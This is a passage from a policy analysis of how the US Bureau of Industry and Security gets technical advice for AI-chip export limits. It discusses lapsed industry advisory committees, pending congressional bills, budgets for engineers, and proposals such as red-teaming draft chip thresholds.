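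Independent analysts now have a slightly better chance of being appointed, because someone who has studied export controls for years but never worked as an engineer could qualify. But they too would have to serve as representatives, since the charter does not provide for outside members who are legally bound to give impartial advice. The nondisclosure agreement is also awkward for people who publish for a living. A researcher who learned in a closed session that BIS was worried about a certain kind of memory would then have to be careful when writing about memory, even from public sources.

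The low cost reflects how little staff work goes into the committee. The $27,498 includes 0.3 of one employee's working year, which implies a full-time salary of at most about $92,000, compared with about $145,000 under the 2024 charter. BIS may have assigned a more junior person or cut other expenses.

ETTAC does not have ISTAC's job of advising on existing products, foreign supply and changes to the control list. The Bureau of Industry and Security's 2024 charter for ETTAC mentioned revisions of the control list and let it work with the committees for particular industries. The bureau's 2026 charter omits both passages, although its general wording may still allow advice on the list. It is unclear which committee would handle a question about next year's limit on AI chips.

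ETTAC is also the committee the public can learn least about, because of exemptions Congress gave it in 2018. While ISTAC was active, outsiders could at least read minutes of its open sessions.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) scheduled an ETTAC meeting for 2 June 2026, with 15 minutes in public followed by up to six and a half hours in private. The law does not require ETTAC to open its meetings. The Bureau's notice was inconsistent about virtual attendance, ruling it out but also listing a contact for people who wanted to attend that way. The Bureau also encouraged participants to name emerging technologies "that are not currently controlled, but should be". This might give more balanced advice to officials who had mostly heard from ISTAC about what to remove from controls, provided that company members do not simply nominate technologies that only their rivals sell.

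### Phone calls, laboratories and other departments

Some companies say they have found nothing to replace the old contacts. A lawyer with clients in the chip industry told Export Compliance Daily that BIS used to answer questions by phone or email, though slowly, and that now there was "just radio silence". *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026) also describes the Commerce Department as "engaging less with industry". BIS loses information too, since companies' questions can alert it to products it did not anticipate when writing a rule.

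Companies can still comment in writing, including on the November 2026 rule about renting chips by remote access. But that rule took effect on publication, so comments can only help with a later revision. Written comments also lack the back-and-forth of a meeting.

One reported new channel is Kessler himself. When companies complain about slow licences, he tells them to simply call him to get one approved, according to several people familiar with the matter who spoke to Bloomberg. These people were anonymous and may have had their own complaints about BIS, and the published reply does not directly address the claim. The claim is plausible because other people described Kessler's close control of licences, and the White House called the bureau's approach "hands-on".

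Calls to one official cannot replace the ordinary system, however. BIS handles more than a hundred applications a day. At ten minutes each, a hundred would take Kessler almost 17 hours, so he can deal personally with only a small share. A phone call is a poor way to choose which, because the caller can describe the product and the customer without a licensing engineer on the line to question the description. It is also unclear whether the penalty for false statements in an application would cover statements made by phone. And each call concerns one licence, so even a well-informed caller does little to help BIS decide where to set a limit.

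BIS has given one technical job to outside laboratories. Under the January 2026 rule, they must test the speed and memory bandwidth of chips such as Nvidia's H200, so BIS needs fewer engineers of its own for that work. Exporters must also meet criteria on security and production, according to Miller & Chevalier's summary of the rule.

These facts were already the easiest to learn. The laboratory does not advise BIS on whether 21,000 was the right limit for processing performance, or on which chips companies plan to release next. An ordinary speed test might also pass a chip that software holds below the limit, even if the buyer could later remove the software, so BIS would need someone who knew to ask for a different test. If the exporter chooses and pays the laboratory, as is common in product testing, the laboratory also has a reason to please the exporter.

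It is unclear who advised BIS on the January limits themselves. ISTAC's last meeting in 2025 that BIS did not cancel was in August, more than four months before the rule. Its members may have discussed the limits then, or companies may have sent their views privately.

BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council, not BIS, wrote the November 2026 rule. The rule requires data centres, chip factories and exporters to find out who owns their customers. That part suits the Treasury well, because it has long dealt with hidden ownership in enforcing financial sanctions. Other parts need people who understand computing. According to BIS's summary of the rule, the licence requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in an online shop. A data centre could use many of the same chips to train a language model, so someone must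 be able to tell the two uses apart from outside. BIS did not say in its announcement who gave the drafters technical advice.

### Whether companies lost influence

People who thought the committees gave companies too much power might welcome their disappearance, and there is some evidence for that view. SIA got neither the revived export subcommittee nor the updated technical committees it had asked for in 2025. Its letter about delays also suggests that even large members could not get routine licences quickly, and that not all of them could settle their problems by calling Kessler.

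A committee is only one way to influence officials, and it is among the easiest to watch. BIS had to announce ISTAC's meetings, seek some balance among the companies and send an employee to attend. None of these requirements apply to a private call or a meeting with a cabinet secretary, which large firms can get more easily. The biggest chipmakers can send their chief executives to Washington, as three of them did in 2023, whereas a toolmaker with fifty employees might have relied on an open committee session. The committees had plenty of members from big companies, so small firms and outsiders probably lost more when the public sessions ended than when the private ones did.

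The January 2026 rule fits the idea that influence moved to higher levels of government. Nvidia gained a chance to sell the H200 in China a few months after the committees had stopped meeting. But the administration had its own reasons to allow more sales. It was negotiating with China over trade, and its July 2025 AI plan called for exporting American AI technology, though to allied countries. The timing shows that Nvidia did not need an active committee to get a favourable rule, but not how it got one.

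The dispute over Megaspeed, the Singaporean firm that bought large numbers of Nvidia's chips, is similarly hard to interpret. In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the Treasury, State and Defense Departments and the US Trade Representative had wanted to restrict exports to Megaspeed for months, but that Commerce had delayed (Broadband Breakfast, *Bessent Blames Lutnick's Commerce Department For Not Restricting Nvidia Chip Exports*, 2026). "Commerce has the pen", he said (Rogelberg, *Scott Bessent says Treasury wanted to blacklist Megaspeed 'for months'*, 2026). The administration put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist that month (CBS News, *Trump administration adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist after Jensen Huang scandal*, 2026).

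The delay helped one of Nvidia's customers, but that is not evidence that Nvidia asked for it. Bessent was also blaming a colleague in public and had a strong incentive to make the Treasury look good. Commerce had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024 and may have wanted to finish that investigation first.

BIS may hold better evidence. According to Transport Topics, Kessler has a computer system for reviewing and blocking licences, which presumably records when each application moved. Auditors could compare those dates with a list of the companies that called, to see whether the callers were mostly large firms and whether they got their licences sooner.

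## Proposals for better technical advice

Most of the industry committees stopped meeting in the autumn of 2025, and the following spring members of Congress proposed to bring them back with a different membership. On 15 April 2026 Michael McCaul introduced H.R. 8284, the *Bureau of Industry and Security License Administration Enhancement Act* (2026). It would require the Commerce Secretary to appoint eight technical advisory committees. One would cover computing, including chips, AI and quantum computers, and would take over much of ISTAC's old subject. The other seven would advise on biotechnology, automation, aerospace, advanced materials, weapons of mass destruction, emerging technologies, and regulations.

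Each committee would have equal numbers of national security experts, academics and technical specialists from industry. Members would serve three-year terms, sign non-disclosure agreements and meet at least every 120 days. They would advise on control parameters and on whether existing controls achieve their purpose. BIS would have to send the minutes of every meeting to two congressional committees within 30 days and list the members on its website.

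The bill provides no money for any of this. If each of the eight committees cost as much as ISTAC's charter estimated for ISTAC, together they would cost about $425,000 a year.

McCaul offered a softer version on 16 June as an *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026).

| | H.R. 8284 as introduced | June amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Equal thirds | The same three groups, in any proportion |
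| Minutes | To Congress within 30 days | No requirement |
| BIS's website | Members and meeting schedule | Members |
| Non-disclosure agreement | Required | Required |

The House Foreign Affairs Committee had amended the April bill before approving it 43 to 1, so the June wording may follow those changes. As of late August, that vote was the latest action on H.R. 8284, according to the bill tracker Modern Action. Senators Kevin Cramer and Andy Kim introduced a companion bill, S. 4835, on 18 June (U.S. Senate, *Bureau of Industry and Security License Administration Enhancement Act*, 2026).

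Rules Committee Print 119-33 is the text of H.R. 8800, the annual defence authorisation bill. The House Rules Committee set a structured rule for the debate, which normally means that members can offer only the amendments the committee has selected, so submitting his text did not guarantee McCaul a vote. The House passed the bill in July by 216 votes to 212, Defense Daily reported. In its bulletin *FY 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*, the trade association ASA said it expected no vote on a compromise with the Senate until after the November elections. Neither of McCaul's texts appears to have become law by early December, though the final defence bill could still include one of them.

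### What equal numbers would change

Equal numbers from each group would help with gaps like the one in the 2022 chip limits. Suppose the computing committee had thirty members, ten from each group, and BIS had shown it the draft limits. Any of the twenty members with no chips to sell could have pointed out, at no loss to themselves, that slowing a chip's connection would take it outside the rule.

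They would help much less if BIS then asked how soon a company could sell such a chip. Only the industry members might know, and H.R. 8284 does not require them to answer. The other twenty members can outvote a chipmaker's employee without learning the chipmaker's plans.

The three labels are also vague. The bill does not define a national security expert, so a retired general on an arms maker's board or a consultant to chipmakers could qualify. It does not make outside members special government employees or require them to disclose their finances. The House text requires non-disclosure agreements that bar unauthorised disclosure, but not use, of what a member learns. Sen. Kevin Cramer's office, in *Cramer, Kim Introduce Legislation to Ensure American Export Security*, nevertheless presents the agreements as a way to stop information from being "leaked or used improperly".

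A strict division into thirds could also leave a committee short of members. If BIS could find only five academics with the time and the right clearance, the committee could have only fifteen members. The June version avoids this problem, but it would allow a committee of twenty-eight company employees, one professor and one retired officer.

Dropping the minutes probably matters more than dropping the equal split. With minutes, congressional staff could compare what a company's employee told the committee about a limit with what the company later sold, which nobody outside BIS can do for the 2022 rule.

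Companies might be less willing to describe next year's chips in a meeting if they knew that Congress would read the minutes. On 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, chairman of the House committee that would receive them, used a power in the 2018 Act to publish information about Nvidia's and AMD's licence applications for China, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). BIS could hear product plans in private and record only the advice, although Congress would then lose part of what it needs to check.

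H.R. 8284 would also change is-informed letters. Michael McCaul complained that the letters left the Defense and State Departments out of national security decisions, according to his office. Under the bill, a licence application that results from a letter would go through the ordinary interagency review, where Defense and Energy engineers could examine it. The letter would lapse 60 days after BIS issued a licence under it unless BIS published the letter or turned it into a regulation. Publication would let independent engineers look for gaps. But if BIS refused every application, the 60 days would never start, and the letter could apparently stay private indefinitely.

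### Thirty-eight engineers

For fiscal 2027, BIS asked Congress for $450 million and 1,077 positions, including 38 for specialised engineers, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg (2026). All 38 would work in Export Administration, the division that writes the rules, but they would mainly support enforcement. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, Kessler (2026) told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July that they would make the technical assessments and licensing determinations on which enforcement cases rest, and serve as technical witnesses in criminal cases.

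In an enforcement case, an engineer must determine whether goods already shipped needed a licence. This takes expertise, and an engineer who has defended a definition in court will know which words are vague. But the work concerns limits that BIS has already set. Unless managers also reserve some of the engineers' time for drafting, 38 more engineers may do little to improve the next limit.

Kessler asked for $11.7 million for these posts, about $308,000 each. He also asked for 370 more enforcement posts, nearly ten for every technical one. A law-firm article, Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides*, objected that BIS's statement included nothing on building up licensing, outreach and guidance. BIS does have a case for more agents, since its *Fiscal Year 2026 President's Budget Request* said that each was handling an average of 26 cases and 19 leads.

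BIS had asked for technical help in its two previous budgets as well.

| Fiscal year | BIS's total request | Item for technical expertise | What Congress did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $223 million | $4 million for data and analysis, no posts | Enacted $191 million |
| 2026 | $303 million | $6 million and 19 engineers | Enacted $235 million |
| 2027 | $450 million | $11.7 million and 38 engineers and other experts | Senate committee draft of $414 million |

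The 2025 figure was the same as in 2024, so BIS got none of the increase it wanted. For 2026 a House draft offered the full $303 million (Export Compliance Daily, *House Funding Bill Backs Big Budget Boost for BIS*, 2025), but Congress enacted much less (Torres, *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*, 2026). Kessler put enforcement's share for 2026 at $122 million, compared with $86 million in 2024. Enforcement therefore received about $36 million of the $44 million increase, leaving about $8 million for everything else, including pay rises. BIS may not have been able to hire many of the 19 engineers, and some of the 38 could be the same posts requested again.

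In a letter published by the advocacy group ARI (2026), a coalition urged Congress to grant the whole 2027 increase. A Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) draft dated 12 November would provide 92 percent of the request. The draft was not yet law, and it set aside no money for engineers.

BIS may not receive all the money Congress approves. In March 2025 the White House budget office withheld $20 million of emergency funds, about a tenth of the bureau's budget, according to Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire*. Senators from both parties disputed the office's authority to accept only part of the emergency money. After such a cut, managers may hesitate to hire engineers permanently.

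### Pay and the way back to industry

BIS also has to persuade good engineers to apply. In January 2026 Representatives Jefferson Shreve and Sydney Kamlager-Dove introduced H.R. 7003, the *BIS STRENGTH Act* (2026). It would let BIS hire up to 25 experts from outside the civil service without the usual competitive hiring process, and pay them as much as the most senior federal specialists. Each could stay for five years, with a possible sixth. Shreve argues that controls work only if BIS has the experts to enforce them.

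The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of bills, put the average cost at about $390,000 per expert per year, including benefits and operating expenses. Its *H.R. 7003, BIS Strategic Talent Recruitment to Enhance National Guardrails* (2026) gives a total of $45 million through 2031. The salary would be much lower than $390,000, and an experienced chip designer who also receives company shares may earn more in industry. The job might suit someone who has already made money in the industry, or a professor on leave.

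BIS would have to spread the twenty-five across everything it controls. If a third of them worked on chips, it would gain about eight chip specialists. But the head of BIS would decide which occupations it needed, so the bill does not guarantee any chip engineers.

CBO assumed that recruitment would start in fiscal 2026 and that all 25 experts would be at work by September 2027. The bill had apparently not become law by the end of fiscal 2026, so the experts would start later than CBO assumed. The bill also leaves the usual background checks in place.

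After five years most of these experts would have to leave, and many would presumably go to chip companies. Section 207 of the federal criminal code permanently bars former officials from representing a company to the government on a specific case they handled, such as a licence application. Highly paid officials also may not lobby their old agency for a year. But a general limit on chips does not count as a specific case, so an engineer who had helped to set one could join a chipmaker and work on a chip just below it, provided they did not reveal confidential information. Congress could forbid such work for a year or two, but that would deter the people the bill is meant to attract.

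Senators Jon Husted and Mark Warner introduced their own version in August. The U.S. Senate's *BIS STRENGTH Act* (2026) states that federal ethics and conflict-of-interest law still applies. It also drops the sixth year, although a later clause still refers to extensions. More usefully, it would require BIS to assess its long-term export-control staffing needs every year. That would cover part of the workforce plan that GAO recommended and Commerce accepted but has not written.

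The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved H.R. 7003 on 22 April, and in June Shreve submitted the text as another *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). Like McCaul's proposal, the text could still become law through the defence bill. The Senate version is S. 5379, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP, *BIS Strategic Talent Recruitment to Enhance National Guardrails for Technological Handling Act*).

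New engineers will not help if their superiors ignore them. H.R. 8289, the *BIS Licensing Efficiency Act of 2026*, introduced by Gregory Meeks and Darrell Issa, would require licensing officers with relevant expertise to play "an essential role" in reviewing every application. That phrase is too vague to stop a senior official from approving a sale over an engineer's objection. The bill's reporting rules are more precise. Every quarter, BIS would have to tell Congress how many applications were on hold, how many a licensing officer had signed off, and how many a second official had countersigned. If hundreds were waiting for a second signature, Congress would know that a shortage of engineers was not the main cause of the delay. GAO would also have to audit the process.

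### Borrowing experts

BIS could get some specialists sooner, without new legislation, by borrowing them under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. The act lets a professor or laboratory scientist work at an agency on loan for up to two years, usually with the option of two more. The agency and the lending institution agree on who pays. Chip companies cannot lend staff this way. Borrowed staff are also subject to section 208, the conflict-of-interest law that does not apply to representative members of the committees.

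Two years is enough to help write a rule, but perhaps not to see how companies respond to it. Fellowships have the same problem. Many fellows are also early in their careers. They can bring current knowledge of AI, but few will have designed a processor.

A standing contract with a national laboratory would give BIS access to equipment as well as people. Before setting a limit, BIS could send the laboratory five chips and a draft performance measure. Scientists would run real weapons calculations and AI training jobs on each chip and report whether the measure ranked the chips in the order of their actual performance. The laboratory should first disclose any contracts with the chips' makers. BIS would still have to choose the limit.

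The broadest proposal came from NSCAI, the commission on AI and national security, which in 2021 recommended a network of existing federally funded research centres and university institutes to advise several agencies on export controls and investment screening. An outside organisation runs such a research centre under a long-term government contract. The centre can see confidential company data that an ordinary contractor cannot, and in return it must stay free of conflicting business interests. The Commerce Department already has one for cybersecurity, which MITRE runs for NIST, the department's standards institute.

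At CBO's figure for technical experts, ten engineers at such a centre would cost about $3.9 million a year. BIS requested almost exactly that amount for "technical expertise" in 2025. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS FY2025 Congressional Budget Submission* (2024), the $4 million would instead have paid for more than 250 detailed studies of companies or sectors and over 450 automatic alerts, for instance when shipments of AI chips to a possible transit country suddenly rose. Officials can use such data to find front companies, but not to judge how easily an engineer could redesign a chip.

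A centre that depends on BIS for its next contract may not want to tell officials that a limit they favour is bad. Requiring the centre to publish its unclassified reasoning, as Goodman and colleagues did in 1995, would help outsiders find mistakes.

Japan has had a permanent centre, the Center for Information on Security Trade Control (CISTEC), since 1989, but exporters support it. It was set up after Toshiba Machine illegally sold the Soviet Union machine tools that could make quieter submarine propellers. CISTEC helps companies classify their products and publishes forms for comparing a product with the control parameters. Specialists from member companies sit on its committees, and CISTEC passes their views about the control lists to the trade ministry.

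CISTEC's clear advantage over ISTAC is that it has its own staff and income, whereas BIS could stop ISTAC's work simply by not calling a meeting. CISTEC also covers many industries, so it probably has less at stake in any one limit than a chipmakers' association does. But its members are still exporters, so while an American CISTEC would give BIS a reliable place to ask how a rule would affect ordinary trade, BIS would still need its own engineers to check the answers.

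### Facts that companies would have to supply

Several measures would make companies disclose more, regardless of who advises BIS. H.R. 3447, a House bill on advanced AI chips, would require companies that make, sell or transfer the chips to give Commerce information on request, even if they do not need a licence. CBO (2026) expected companies to have the information readily available and estimated that complying would cost them less than $214 million a year, the threshold at which it reports a bill as a large burden on business.

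The November 2026 rule on remote access, which is already in force, requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. BIS exempts chips for companies with American headquarters or parents if certain reporting requirements are met. A company that wants to avoid waiting months for a licence therefore has a good reason to report.

Both measures mainly concern where chips go, so they would help BIS trace smuggling. They would do little to reveal companies' plans for new products, which are the facts companies can most easily withhold while officials are setting a limit. BIS may already have part of the power it needs to get those plans. Companies are legally required to answer the surveys it sends under the Defense Production Act, and the House's defence bill would renew that act through 2031. But the surveys are meant to measure the health of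 the defence industry, so companies might challenge one that asked about unreleased chips in order to restrict those chips.

A disclosure rule for advisers would be narrower and probably easier to defend. Before commenting on a draft limit, an industry member would have to tell BIS which of their employer's current and planned products were close to that limit. The member could do this privately, since no company will describe its next chip in front of competitors. The rule would have to cover products close to any of the limits. The A800's data rate, for example, was a third below the 2022 data-rate threshold, but its computing score was only 4 percent above the computing threshold.

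Such a rule would cover only plans that existed when BIS asked and that the member knew about. Companies might respond by sending compliance staff who had no contact with the design team. BIS could require a senior product manager at each company to sign the statement, and penalise false ones. None of the bills on the committees or on hiring contains a rule like this.

### Trying to beat a draft limit

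BIS can also look for possible redesigns without knowing anyone's plans. It could give a few independent engineers a draft rule and ask them to design the most useful chip the rule would allow. They would start with a chip BIS wanted to restrict, change one property at a time until the chip fell outside the rule, and estimate how much performance the buyer would lose.

With the 2022 limits and Nvidia's A100, the exercise would have taken an afternoon. The A100 scored 4,992 and the limit was 4,800:

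4,800 ÷ 4,992 ≈ 0.96

A company could therefore have avoided the rule either by slowing the chip's processing by about 4 percent, without changing its connections, or by slowing the connections, as Nvidia did. The engineers would then have needed longer to estimate how much each change would hinder a buyer who wanted to train a large AI model.

The 2023 limits do better on the same test. An A100 slowed to a score of 4,799 would have a performance density of 4,799 ÷ 826, or about 5.81, just below the limit of 5.92. BIS would no longer normally refuse its export, but the seller would have to notify BIS, which could object. The engineers might also have found the gap that Nvidia later used for the H20.

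Six engineers working for four weeks would cost about $180,000 at CBO's rate. BIS could borrow them from universities and laboratories without a new law. The main risk is a leak, because a chipmaker would gain a lot from seeing the draft early. The engineers would therefore need to have no ties to the industry and to accept limits on working for it soon afterwards. Officials in a hurry might also object to the delay, but four weeks would give Chinese buyers far less time to stockpile equipment than the six months BIS ruled out in 2022.
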